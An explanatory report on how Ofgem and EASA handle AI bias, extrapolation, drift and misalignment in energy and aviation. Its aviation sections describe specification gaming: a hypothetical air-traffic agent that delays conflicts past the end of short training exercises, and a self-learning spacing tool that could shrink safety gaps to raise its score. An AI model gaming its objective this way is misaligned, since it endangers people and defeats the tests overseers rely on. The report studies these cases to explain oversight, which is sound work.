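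| Subject | Draft, December 2024 | First edition, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI officer | Organisations "are expected to designate" one | Organisations should consider the benefits of designating one |
| Boards | AI strategies "are expected to be driven" at board and senior management levels | AI strategies "are often driven" at those levels |
| Opening of each main chapter | "Expectation" | "Good practice" |

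The new wording on boards only describes what companies tend to do, so companies no longer have anything in that sentence to comply with. The wording on AI officers is a compromise because Ofgem kept "should".

Energy UK did not get everything it wanted. Some of its members feared that separate principles for energy would discourage growth and confuse customers, but Ofgem kept its four outcomes. Energy UK had also asked Ofgem to state explicitly that the guidance created no new requirements. The draft's introduction, also in *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, had listed avoiding "additional requirements on licensees" as an aim. In the first edition, Ofgem replaced that aim with a statement that the guidance provides context and complements the existing rules.

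Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* (2025) summarises the views of 42 respondents. Some wanted less prescription, while others wanted more specific responsibilities for regulated companies. Some also found the definition of AI too vague. Ofgem wrote that it had "fully addressed these issues". That seems overstated, because the first edition of the guidance defines AI as computer systems that can perform tasks usually requiring human intelligence, and a company could still struggle to tell whether a simple automatic billing program counts.

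### What Ofgem means by bias

Ofgem published the current edition of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* on 13 May 2026. It primarily uses bias to mean unfair bias, which its opening chapters describe as "unintentional bias that can result in direct or indirect discrimination". In British equality law, direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or disability. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule to everyone that puts people with such a characteristic at a disadvantage and that the organisation cannot justify.

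The glossary entry for "algorithmic bias" is less useful. Ofgem took it from the UK Parliament's science office, and it lists possible sources of bias, such as biased training data or biased human decisions, but does not define bias. Ofgem also does not tell companies how to measure bias, so a supplier that wanted to check a model for unfair bias would have to choose its own measure, such as equal detection rates or equal false alarm rates.

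Later in the document, Ofgem uses "bias" in other senses. In the risk chapter it means data bias ("bias in training data"). In the appendix on data, Ofgem asks companies to remove "biases" and also to address unfairness in the data, as though these were separate tasks. In the chapter of examples, Ofgem writes that companies using AI for forecasting need to understand the "required accuracy, biases, and the available data". A forecast of wind power or of a transformer's remaining life does not treat anyone unfairly, so Ofgem almost certainly means statistical bias here. It doesn't mark the change in meaning, and a forecaster who had read only the opening chapters could think the word refers to discrimination.

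Ofgem connects data bias to unfair bias most clearly in its example of people who do not use digital services and so may be poorly represented in training data. Suppose a network company uses records from its app and website to train a model to find households that need help during a power cut. Of 1,000 households that need help, 800 use the app or website and 200 do not. If the model finds 90% of the digital users but only 40% of the others, it misses 120 of the 200 offline households. If the company tests the model only on its digital records, it will measure 90% and will not learn about those 120 households. Ofgem recommends trials and other ways of reaching excluded consumers, including work with other organisations. Older and disabled people are more likely to be offline, so the model could discriminate indirectly even though being offline is not a protected characteristic.

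Energy UK had raised a case that fits this definition poorly, in which a supplier uses AI to give customers different levels of service depending on how much debt they have. If the supplier did this on purpose, the bias would be intentional, and debt is not a protected characteristic either. However, the supplier's licence also requires it to treat consumers fairly, a duty wider than the guidance's account of bias.

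### Substitutes for misalignment and extrapolation

Both editions of Ofgem's guidance define "alignment" in the glossary. Ofgem took the definition from the 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report: ensuring that an AI system's goals and behaviours are "in line with its developer's values and intentions". The rest of the guidance never uses the word in this sense. This may be for the best, because a pricing model could do exactly what its developer intended and still overcharge customers.

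Ofgem asks companies to assess "potential failure modes and maloperation" and any unintended consequences. Engineers use "maloperation" to mean equipment operating wrongly, such as a safety switch that cuts the power when there is no fault. Ofgem does not define the term, which covers both misaligned systems and merely incompetent ones. Its examples include inappropriate shutdowns that spread through a system, drones that crash into infrastructure, and false statements that language models make up. Ofgem warns that maloperation can look exactly like normal operation until someone makes additional checks.

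Ofgem comes closer to the research idea when it discusses AI that controls physical equipment, including battery storage. It wants controls to ensure that the system "functions as defined" and that its "outcomes are as required". The battery dispatcher in the earlier example would pass the first check, because its designers had defined its job as earning revenue, but fail the second, because the hospital lost power. A company that made both checks could catch specification gaming without knowing the term. It might also catch goal misgeneralisation, but only if it tested the dispatcher in a storm.

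In its advice on trading, Ofgem says that an AI system may break competition law if its effect is to fix prices or to pass sensitive information between competitors. Investigators would not need to establish the system's goal or whether anyone had intended that effect.

Ofgem's glossary defines "model drift" as unforeseen change over time in the domain where a system is used, which makes its outputs less accurate. This is close to research usage, although foreseeable change, such as a steady rise in the number of electric cars, can also make a demand model less accurate. The risk chapter also uses "drift" for changes in the AI system's own behaviour. Ofgem suggests watching for drift by comparing the system with a conventional one, a different AI model or a digital twin (a computer simulation of the physical equipment).

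Extrapolation is harder to find. Ofgem names the prediction of storm damage as a use of AI, but it mentions only general limits of "accuracy and uncertainty", whereas the US department warned about extreme weather. The glossary even treats part of the idea as a strength, describing "adaptivity" as an ability to make decisions "outside the context of a system's training data". Some of Ofgem's practical advice would still help. It recommends specifying a system's inputs, and it suggests using AI models only for particular conditions or alongside traditional models. The owner of the outage forecaster could follow this advice by switching to a traditional model whenever gusts exceeded 80 kilometres per hour, but would have to recognise the problem with little help from the guidance.

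### Explainability and agents in version 2

The main additions in 2026 concern transparency and explainability, two of the ideas that Ofgem had moved below outcomes in 2024. Ofgem held workshops on them that January and February. In the foreword to version 2, its interim chief executive, Tim Jarvis, says companies have moved from early pilots to everyday use of AI, including in customer service, pricing and automated decisions that directly affect people.

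Under a new governance practice, companies should keep records of the basis for AI decisions, make named people responsible for checking and interpreting results, and let users escalate decisions that seem "incorrect, biased or opaque". Appendix 6, also new, distinguishes transparency from explainability, terms that people often use interchangeably. Transparency is responsible disclosure about the use of AI, and it need not include a company's own code or data. Explainability means explaining clearly, in a way that suits the audience, how a system reached its result and how it was designed and deployed. Affected people should be able to understand an output and challenge it.

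In another new passage, Ofgem warns that a supplier could use an opaque model to infer a family's circumstances from its electricity use, and that this could affect the family's prices or access to services without their knowledge. An explanation would help a customer correct a wrong meter reading, but it would not tell her whether the model treats disabled customers worse on average, which requires comparing groups. Ofgem also concedes in its introduction that nobody can completely explain an AI system, which is presumably why it asks only for "proportionate" explanations.

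Ofgem cites the growing use of "more advanced and agentic AI systems" as a reason for these changes. Yet version 2 has no practice specifically for agents, and its glossary defines them in the same words as the first edition. A company that wanted to know which actions an agent should never take without approval would have to work from the general advice on human oversight and guardrails. That advice warns about both overconfidence and lack of trust in AI. Researchers call this overconfidence automation bias, though Ofgem does not classify it as bias.

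### Legal force

The guidance is not binding in itself, so a supplier does not break a rule merely by never considering whether to appoint an AI officer. Ofgem's web page, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, describes the guidance as good practice "which we encourage the sector to adopt". Legislation and licence conditions prevail if they conflict with it.

Existing duties bind energy companies that use AI. Suppliers' licences require them to treat consumers fairly and to have the operational capability to do their job. Wholesale traders must follow market integrity rules, and operators of essential services must follow regulations on network security. If an AI system causes a company to breach these duties, Ofgem can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate consumers. Using AI does not excuse the breach or make it less serious.

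Energy UK wanted Ofgem to promise that failing to follow the guidance would not itself lead to compliance action. Version 2 contains no such promise. Instead, Ofgem states that it may consider a company's adherence to AI standards and frameworks when it assesses compliance. It also brought back some of the language that Energy UK disliked, in a new paragraph under which companies "are expected to identify, assess and prioritise" AI risks. The guidance remains voluntary, but a company that ignored it would probably find it harder to defend itself after something went wrong.

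The guidance is also for technology companies, many of which hold no energy licence. Energy UK warned that enforcing it only against licensed companies would make competition unfair. Ofgem holds that a company cannot outsource responsibility for safety, security, fairness or sustainability, so a supplier has to protect itself through its contracts with AI developers.

### Assurance and the technical sandbox

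In *AI assurance* (June 2026), Ofgem acknowledged that governance and risk management "may not always provide sufficient confidence" about how AI performs in practice. Its working definition of assurance is measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets relevant criteria, including whether it operates in line with "intended objectives" and stays robust "under changing operational conditions". The first criterion is close to asking whether a system is misaligned, and the second covers distribution shift, so the document is closer to the research ideas than most of Ofgem's guidance.

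It also reported that the industry lacks a shared understanding of what evidence would be enough. *Response to Ofgem's call for input on AI assurance* (2026), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, includes a difficult case under the heading "wider benefit and individual detriment". For example, a model might shorten power cuts on average but lengthen them for one village, and evidence about the average outcome would make it look like a success.

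The call for input closed on 12 August and introduced no requirements. Ofgem had planned a formal consultation for early 2027 if the case for assurance guidance was strong, but by 18 November 2026 it had already published *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, a consultation on a proposal to introduce such guidance. The guidance would also be good practice.

Companies can already discuss real or hypothetical uses of AI with Ofgem in its AI Reg Lab. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) favours "human-led, AI-assisted" decisions, and Ofgem is considering the findings as it reviews its guidance. The technical sandbox would also let companies test systems away from live operations and real consumers. Energy UK (2026) welcomed the idea, and in June Ofgem decided to run it as a 12-month pilot. Only licensees, market participants and operators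 of essential services can lead a project, though they may bring in technology companies as partners. A successful test will not count as regulatory approval, according to Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026).

The sandbox could be Ofgem's best tool for studying extrapolation. Respondents wanted synthetic data (artificially generated records) to test rare scenarios, and Ofgem agreed to support its use. A company could then try its outage forecaster on an invented storm stronger than any in its records. The result would depend on how realistically the storm's damage had been modelled, and the records contain no example of such damage to check the model against. Ofgem aimed to open applications in late autumn 2026, start testing in early 2027 and publish the lessons by the end of that year. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced that applications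 are open.

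## European aviation: extrapolation becomes a question of operating limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with extrapolation by asking developers to declare the conditions in which a learned component may be used. They must show that it works within those limits, and another part of the system must take over outside them. Aviation has long applied the same idea to whole aircraft through the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which each aircraft type must operate properly.

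EASA approves aircraft designs and drafts safety rules for the European Union. In March 2024 it set out its approach to AI in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a concept paper. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 systems share tasks with them and act under human oversight. EASA calls the paper's contents "a first set of usable objectives", not definitive guidance, so they are not binding. A manufacturer may still have to deal with them, because EASA can refer to them in the documents it writes for individual certification projects.

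### The declared domain

The concept paper's glossary has no entry for extrapolation. The word appears only under "situation representation", where it means projecting the current situation into the near future. EASA splits the research idea of extrapolation among several terms that depend on the "operational design domain", the declared set of conditions in which an AI component should work. EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system around the component, whereas carmakers apply "operational design domain" to the whole vehicle.

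A declared domain can be more precise than a list of minimum and maximum values. EASA lets the limits of one parameter depend on another, so the engineer with the electrical cable could allow 400 amps on cold days but not on hot days, when that current would fall outside the convex hull of the data. The domain also includes how often values occur, so a cable that always runs at 200 amps may not match the domain even though it stays within the declared range.

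EASA also has names for the kinds of data a component may receive. Suppose the owner of the outage forecaster declares a domain of gusts from 40 to 80 kilometres per hour and temperatures from −5 to 30 °C.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary data inside the domain | A 60 km/h gust at 15 °C |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | An 80 km/h gust at 15 °C |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters are at their limits | An 80 km/h gust at −5 °C |
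| Outlier | At least one parameter is out of range | A 120 km/h gust at 15 °C |
| Inlier | A data error puts a value inside the domain | A 120 km/h gust recorded as 75 because the sensor reports miles per hour |
| Novelty | The data fit the declared domain, but a better description would have excluded them | A 60 km/h gust when ice has coated the power lines, if nobody listed ice as a parameter |

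The terms edge case and corner case here follow the definitions in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023). Their wording is that a corner case has "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case, but they treat the categories as separate, and the corner cases they work through have two parameters at their limits. Some corners lie outside the domain because nobody intends the system to work there, and EASA calls these infeasible corner cases. An aeroplane standing still at 15,000 feet would be one, since no airport is that high.

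The category of a data point also depends on which part of the system receives it. Kaakai and colleagues imagined a take-off component that operates at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. They supposed there were too few records of take-offs below sea level to train on, so they limited the component's learned model to altitudes at or above sea level. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is then an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component. The component must recognise this input and handle it without the model. The model has to extrapolate only if that check fails.

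EASA defines "generalisation capability" as the ability to produce models that perform well on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. A good result on a generalisation test is therefore not evidence that a model can extrapolate. EASA puts edge cases, corner cases and out-of-distribution data under a separate heading, "robustness in adverse conditions". AI researchers often use "generalisation" for performance on both kinds of data, so a supplier who reports that a model generalises well may mean more than EASA's term covers, or may have tested less than a customer assumes.

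### Learning assurance

Engineers write conventional aircraft software from written requirements and check that the code meets them. They can't do this with a learned model, because its behaviour comes from data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason existing aviation standards are not enough for AI. EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which covers everything a developer does to gain enough confidence that no uncorrected error in the learning process will stop the component performing as required.

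The developer first describes who will use the system and for what, including scenarios in which the system encounters conditions it was not designed for. The developer uses this description to define the operational domain of the whole system, and then the more detailed domain of the AI component. EASA asks developers to trace the component's parameters back to the system's parameters where possible, so that an engineer who later wants to change a wind limit can find out where it came from.

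The owner then has to show that the data cover the declared domain. EASA calls a data set representative if its key characteristics have a similar distribution to the inputs the system will receive in operation. Suppose the outage forecaster was trained on 500 storms, but only 10 of them had gusts above 60 kilometres per hour. The records span the whole declared range, so a gust of 70 would not be an outlier, but they contain very little evidence about the upper half of the domain. The owner would have to find more records of strong storms or lower the limit.

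The developer then tests the trained model on unseen data to estimate how well it generalises, and separately tests it at the edges and corners of the domain. After the system enters service, someone has to check that inputs stay within the domain and that their distribution does not drift. EASA (2026) recommended that aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific ask applicants how they will detect data drift after deployment. It also suggested asking what the system should not be used for.

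EASA states these objectives but does not prescribe tools for meeting them. Werner and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with a standard table format for describing a domain. They tested it on a version of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. ACAS X relies on precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so engineers have trained neural networks to compress them. This is a favourable case for learning assurance because the original data contain the answers the network should give, whereas most learned models have no such reference answers. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are also developing a certification process for aviation AI, which Werner and colleagues expected them to publish in 2026.

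### The aircraft-spacing tool

One example in EASA's concept paper is COAST, a tool that stops using its learned models wherever developers have not shown them to be safe. It helps air traffic controllers space out landing aircraft. Controllers traditionally keep a minimum distance between arrivals because each aircraft leaves swirling air behind it, known as wake turbulence, which can destabilise the next one. In a strong headwind, aircraft move more slowly over the ground, so they take longer to cover that distance and fewer can land each hour. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, developed COAST to help controllers keep a minimum time between aircraft instead.

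Suppose the minimum distance is 5 nautical miles and the following aircraft normally approaches at 150 knots (nautical miles per hour), covering that distance in 120 seconds. If a headwind cuts its ground speed to 125 knots, the same distance takes 144 seconds, so the gap could be reduced to 4.17 nautical miles and still take 120 seconds to cover. But if the aircraft's ground speed is actually 140 knots, it will cover the shorter gap in only 107 seconds.

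The tool therefore has to predict how fast each aircraft will fly and allow for errors in the prediction. One learned model estimates how long the following aircraft will take, and four others add margins for the variation between flights. The controller sees a marker on the radar display at the distance the tool calculated. EASA's example classes the tool as Level 1 because the controller keeps full authority over the landing traffic.

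EUROCONTROL's safety standard is that landings should be as safe as before. For each aircraft type, analysts collect the times that separated pairs of landing aircraft under the old distance rule in light winds. They find the 50th, 10th and 1st percentiles, the times that 50%, 10% and 1% of pairs fell below. When aircraft are exactly on the tool's markers, the share of pairs below each of those times must be no larger than it was under the old rule, whatever the wind. The figures below are invented results for 1,000 test landings.

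| Percentile | Time in light wind (seconds) | Pairs allowed below it | Pairs below it with the tool | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 120 | 500 | 470 | Yes |
| 10th | 108 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| 1st | 100 | 10 | 14 | No |

The analysts would have approved this tool if they had checked only the median. But the closest pairs are the most dangerous, and there are 14 of them, which exceeds the limit of 10.

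EUROCONTROL does not have enough data to prove that the learned models meet the limits for every combination of inputs. It therefore uses "coverage functions" to mark the inputs for which the models have met the limits. Analysts take landings not used in training and group them by characteristics such as wind, runway, aircraft type and airline. A group counts as covered if its share of short gaps is within the limits, allowing a small tolerance, and if it has enough landings to be confident that the result is not due to chance.

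The second condition can be demanding. Suppose the analysts want 95% confidence and a rare aircraft type has made only 50 test landings, none of them below the 1st-percentile time. The highest true share of short gaps, p, that is still compatible with this record satisfies:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 5.8%, above the 1% limit, so the aircraft type is not covered, even though the models have made no serious mistake with it. It would take about 300 landings without a single short gap to bring p down to 1%.

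When an aircraft approaches, the tool checks whether the aircraft's characteristics are covered. If they are, the learned models set the distance. If not, a conservative model without machine learning sets it. The airport may then lose some landing capacity, but nobody has to rely on an untested prediction.

With this method, the analysts check how accurate the models have been for similar aircraft in similar conditions, and how many such cases there have been. They don't need to settle whether image classifiers are always extrapolating, or whether an approaching aircraft lies inside the training data in some geometric sense.

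The groups can still be too broad. The data may cover an aircraft type and a strong crosswind separately but rarely include both together, and the coverage functions will only detect this if an expert has chosen to test that combination. EUROCONTROL does test some combinations, and it has other safeguards. The calculated wake distance can't exceed the old distance rule, and the displayed gap can't be smaller than the minimum for radar separation. These limits would not catch a moderate error that stays within both. Engineers must also compare the learned models with a physics-based one and investigate the cases that differ most. EASA's example has only a placeholder, "the real criteria should be defined here", for how closely the two must agree.

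### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage functions check only the characteristics that someone thought to record. Suppose an airport introduces a new procedure in which aircraft slow down later in their approach. The aircraft then cover the last few miles faster than the tool predicts, so the gaps between them shrink. The wind, runway, aircraft type and airline are all familiar, so the tool keeps using its learned models.

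EASA would call these landings novelties, since they fit the declared domain only because it has no parameter for the approach procedure. They are also an example of hyperpolation, because the approach procedure never varied in the training data. EASA's remedy is to analyse novelties and, where appropriate, update the domain. Engineers could add the procedure as a parameter and use the conservative model for these landings until they had enough data to test the learned models.

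The remedy only works once somebody has noticed the novelty, and checking the inputs cannot reveal it. Engineers would have to watch the results, which may take a while. If the new procedure tripled the share of very short gaps from 1% to 3%, they could expect three in the first 100 landings, but a tool still at its 1% limit would produce three or more about 8% of the time by chance. They would also need records of each landing, which the part of the tool that calculates the distance does not keep. EASA expects the organisation that builds that part into an air traffic system to provide them.

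An overlooked condition is easier to catch if it pushes a listed parameter past its limit. Kaakai and colleagues point out that heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. The first such take-off would be an outlier, so a monitor could report it. The designers could then exclude cargo aircraft or raise the limit to Mach 0.5, but they could justify the higher limit only if they also had data at those speeds.

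Goal misgeneralisation can go unnoticed in the same way as the new approach procedure. The designers of the coin game could easily have left the coin's position out of the declared domain, since the coin never moved in training. A level with the coin elsewhere would then have been a novelty, and the agent would have run past the coin without setting off an alarm. EASA's method might have helped if it had led the designers to ask which features of their levels never changed.

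### From guidance towards law

EASA is now turning its guidance into formal specifications, partly because of the EU AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight, apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amended the EU's main aviation regulation to oblige the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that serve as safety components. Because this duty falls on the Commission, a manufacturer cannot breach Article 108 by failing to declare an operating domain.

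On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal in response to the Act. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft that EASA consults on before issuing an opinion or a decision. This one contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with guidance and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods that EASA has agreed in advance to accept for meeting a rule. The group that helped write it included Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The consultation closed in February 2026.

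The declared domain will probably remain in the final rules, because EASA's terms of reference for the project, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the second issue of the concept paper. The project starts with a general framework and later adapts the rules to particular fields, such as aircraft design, air traffic management and drones. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for specific fields. As of early December 2026, EASA does not appear to have published the second proposal or a final decision on the first, so NPA 2025-07 remains a non-binding draft.

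In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) would extend the guidance to more AI techniques and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human user present. The spacing tool can hand over to a conservative model, and a controller is still there to judge the result, but a Level 3 system that left its domain might have to reach a safe state without human help.

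The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was due to enter into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It extended the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. The legislators called the extension a technical correction, and it leaves aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures in place.

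A change to the definition of "safety component" could matter more to developers. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of May 2026, explains that the term should not include AI intended solely for purposes like user assistance or service efficiency. The spacing tool would probably still count as a safety component, because its marker shows controllers the smallest gap that protects an aircraft from the wake of the one ahead. A developer might nevertheless describe the tool as user assistance or a way to improve efficiency, since it assists controllers and lets more aircraft land in strong winds.

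## Aviation regulators on unfair bias and on systems that game their objective

EASA addressed unfair bias and specification gaming in an annex to its 2024 concept paper, where it turned a general EU ethics checklist into objectives for aviation. It considered unfair bias only in cases that affect safety. On gaming, it said it would not accept systems that keep learning in service, but a system can learn to game its objective during training. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those still learning, and it advises engineers not to describe AI as if it were a person.

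### A general checklist rewritten for aviation

An expert group advising the European Commission published the checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in 2020 so that developers in any industry could assess their own systems. Its seven groups of questions cover subjects from human oversight to accountability. EASA matched each one to the objectives in its concept paper that address it and gave a short rationale. Like the rest of the paper, the annex does not bind applicants, the companies seeking EASA's approval.

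EASA reworded or dropped the questions it thought unsuitable, and usually gave a reason. For example, ALTAI calls for developers to tell users about a system's benefits, and EASA removed this because it does not concern safety risk. It also dropped a question about using publicly available, state-of-the-art tools to understand the data, which it considered too prescriptive. These changes show which general concerns about AI the agency considers part of its job.

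### What EASA means by bias

EASA defines bias in two ways in its glossary and tells readers to choose between them by context. Bias in the data means that the available data do not represent the population or phenomenon under study, which is the usual research sense of data bias. Bias in the model means error from wrong assumptions in the learning process. EASA adds that high bias can lead to underfitting, in which a model is too simple to capture the pattern in its data. The straight line the engineer fitted to the cable losses is an example.

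EASA's definition of model bias is narrower than statistical bias because it covers only errors that come from wrong assumptions. If a wind sensor always reads 5 knots too high, a model trained on its readings will predict winds 5 knots too high on average, and a statistician would call the model biased. But the model's assumptions about the shape of the pattern may still be correct, and the readings may come from the right airports and seasons. EASA would treat this as a failure of data accuracy, which has its own glossary entry.

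Neither definition mentions how a system treats people. EASA covers that under "fairness", which it defines as equal opportunities and non-discriminatory practices for individuals or groups of users. Ofgem used one word for these different meanings, so EASA's separate entries make it easier for engineers to tell whether a passage on bias requires them to examine the data, the model or the treatment of people.

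### Unfair bias only where it affects safety

In the annex, applicants first check whether their system could affect diversity, non-discrimination or fairness in a way that also matters for safety. If so, they work through this group of questions; otherwise, they record the analysis and declare the questions non-applicable.

For many aviation systems, the declaration is clearly right. One of EASA's examples is a tool for finding damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts, and a fairness study of it would be a waste of time. Applicants must write down why the questions do not apply, so EASA can dispute their reasons.

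Other systems clearly pass the safety test. Suppose an airport uses an AI tool to check that pilots repeat instructions correctly over the radio. Of 10,000 replies, 9,500 come from pilots whose accents are common at that airport and 500 from pilots with other accents. The tool misinterprets 1% of replies from the larger group and 8% from the smaller one, so it makes 95 + 40 = 135 errors, an overall rate of 1.35%. That would satisfy a limit of 2%, yet the tool is eight times as likely to misinterpret a pilot from the smaller group. If it misses a pilot's mistake, an aircraft could end up at the wrong altitude.

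EASA mostly addresses such unfair bias with checks it already requires for other reasons: whether the data are representative and accurate, whether the trained model shows bias, and how the system performs in service. These checks may not be enough. A training set in which 5% of replies come from the smaller group counts as representative because the share is the same in operation, but it may still contain too few examples for the tool to learn those accents. The annex also includes a question about testing for specific groups, which EASA links to its robustness tests. Those tests would reveal the 8% error rate if the applicant grouped pilots by accent.

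The applicant would then have to decide whether a gap of 7 percentage points is acceptable, because a definition of fairness doesn't set a limit on the difference between groups. ALTAI asked developers for a quantitative way to test their definition of fairness. EASA replied that applicants who use its own definition, which it took from EU non-discrimination guidelines, need no such analysis or metrics. It also said that consulting affected communities was unnecessary because the guidelines already take them into account. The lack of a required metric is surprising in aviation, where the developers of the aircraft-spacing tool had to count the closest 1% of landings.

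The safety test also treats similar errors differently depending on their direction. EASA lists the assessment of training performance as a possible use of AI. Suppose a tool grades 100 competent trainee pilots from each of two groups and fails 5 from one group and 20 from the other. These errors put no incompetent pilot in a cockpit, so the developer could argue that the disparity is irrelevant to safety. If the tool had instead passed 5 incompetent trainees from one group and 20 from the other, it would be a safety problem. General laws against discrimination still protect the trainees who failed unfairly, but an aviation inspector would have no reason to look for such cases.

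A grading tool that accurately copies instructors' harsh marks for one group would discriminate without any technical fault, as would a lending model that reproduces past unfairness. EASA makes this kind of discrimination harder to see by rewording ALTAI's question about how people can report problems. ALTAI lists discrimination alongside bias and poor performance, whereas EASA moves it to the end of the sentence to present it as a consequence of the other two. The grading tool performs well by its developers' standard, so an engineer who looked for a technical fault first might never consider discrimination.

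EASA mostly limits this part of the annex to people who build or use the system. ALTAI also includes a question about others whom the system might affect. EASA interpreted these others as the general public and argued that applicants need not address the question because aviation rules already protect the public's safety. The safety rules therefore protect passengers, but the annex would not cover an airline's rebooking tool that always put disabled passengers last.

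EASA has since described fairness a little more broadly. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA placed fairness under ethics and societal acceptance, and called it especially relevant where AI may influence safety-related decisions "or use sensitive operational or personal data". The grading tool would probably fall into the second group. Slides from November 2025 on the website of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describe an ethics assessment planned for the coming rules and call for developers to identify, monitor and eventually eliminate bias. If the final rules follow these descriptions, applicants may find it harder to dismiss unfair bias just because it puts nobody in danger.

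### Refusing systems that learn in service

ALTAI also asks whether developers have considered the consequences of a system "learning novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". This describes specification gaming without using the term. But the question is a follow-up to one about continual learning, so a developer whose system stops learning before release would naturally skip it. EASA kept this arrangement and answered both questions with the same statement, that learning in operation is outside the scope of its guidance, so it will not accept such applications "at this stage".

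EASA calls this kind of learning "online learning", in which a model's parameters change continuously as it receives data in service. In offline learning, developers freeze the model at the end of development. EASA's refusal of online learning ensures that the model that goes into service is the one that passed the tests. Suppose the aircraft-spacing tool could adjust itself after every landing and its score rewarded the number of landings per hour. Months after EASA had approved it, the tool might learn to shorten the gaps between aircraft to raise its score, whereas a frozen model could not change after approval.

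A frozen system can, however, still exploit a loophole it learned in training. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block and the boat that went round in circles both learned to exploit loopholes during training, so freezing them would have preserved the behaviour. Even a simple classifier can have this problem. Suppose developers score a runway debris detector by the share of images it classifies correctly, and only 1 image in 1,000 shows debris. A detector that always reports a clear runway will score 99.9%.

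The developers would soon notice, because they know the right answer for each image and can count the missed debris. Such errors are harder to notice in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and receives rewards for their effects, because nobody has a list of correct actions to compare with its choices. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes such a system, which directs aircraft by changing their heading and altitude. Its reward has three parts, for keeping aircraft on their routes, keeping them apart and avoiding excessive commands.

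Suppose developers train a similar agent in simulated exercises that last 20 minutes, with this score:

score = −2 × nautical miles off route − 1 × commands given − 100 × losses of separation

A loss of separation means two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In one exercise, this will happen at minute 12 unless the agent intervenes.

| What the agent does | Miles off route | Commands | Loss of separation | Score after 20 minutes | Score after 30 minutes |
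|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Minute 12 | −100 | −100 |
| Delays the conflict | 1 | 1 | Minute 22 | −3 | −103 |
| Resolves the conflict | 6 | 2 | None | −14 | −14 |

The agent learns to delay the conflict because the exercise ends before the aircraft come too close. If the developers then freeze the agent and test it in more 20-minute exercises, it will score better than one that keeps the aircraft safely apart. It could then cause an accident in service even though it is no longer learning.

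The researchers working on the real agent are considering several ways to explain its behaviour. They could measure how certain it is about what to do, but an agent with a reliable loophole may be very certain. They could also examine each part of the reward separately, but that would show a perfect separation record in the 20-minute exercises. Changing the agent's inputs and observing its response is more promising. If the agent can observe how much time is left, testers could change that number and see whether it starts to resolve conflicts instead of delaying them.

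Conventional aviation practice offers some protection here, because engineers write a system's requirements separately from the score used in training. EASA expects applicants to verify that the system meets every requirement. The delayed conflict violates a requirement to keep aircraft apart at all times, whatever the agent scored, but testers will see this only if they run the exercise past minute 22. EASA also expects monitoring in service, which could reveal such conflicts once they start happening.

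The 2024 guidance did not yet cover reinforcement learning, so it would not have applied to this agent anyway. That limit probably did more to keep out specification gaming than the refusal of online learning did. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 covers supervised learning, in which developers supply the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which a system looks for patterns without them. It still leaves reinforcement learning for later, along with generative AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

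### Proposed Issue 3

The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, covers reinforcement learning. EASA's download page still labelled it as proposed in early December, so the 2024 issue remained the latest final version.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay for non-experts, explains the foreword and introduction of the new issue. It does not cover the technical chapters, so it does not explain how EASA wants developers to design rewards or test for specification gaming. According to the essay, EASA's general approach is to accept that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and to ask developers for evidence that their training data, scenarios or stored knowledge are correct, complete and representative.

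Scenarios matter most for reinforcement learning, because an agent learns from the situations its developers simulate. If some exercises lasted an hour, delaying a conflict by ten minutes would no longer improve the agent's score. But better scenarios cannot fix every scoring rule. If the agent lost points only for conflicts inside its own sector of airspace, more varied exercises would give it more practice at pushing conflicts across the boundary. Its developers would have to change the penalty itself.

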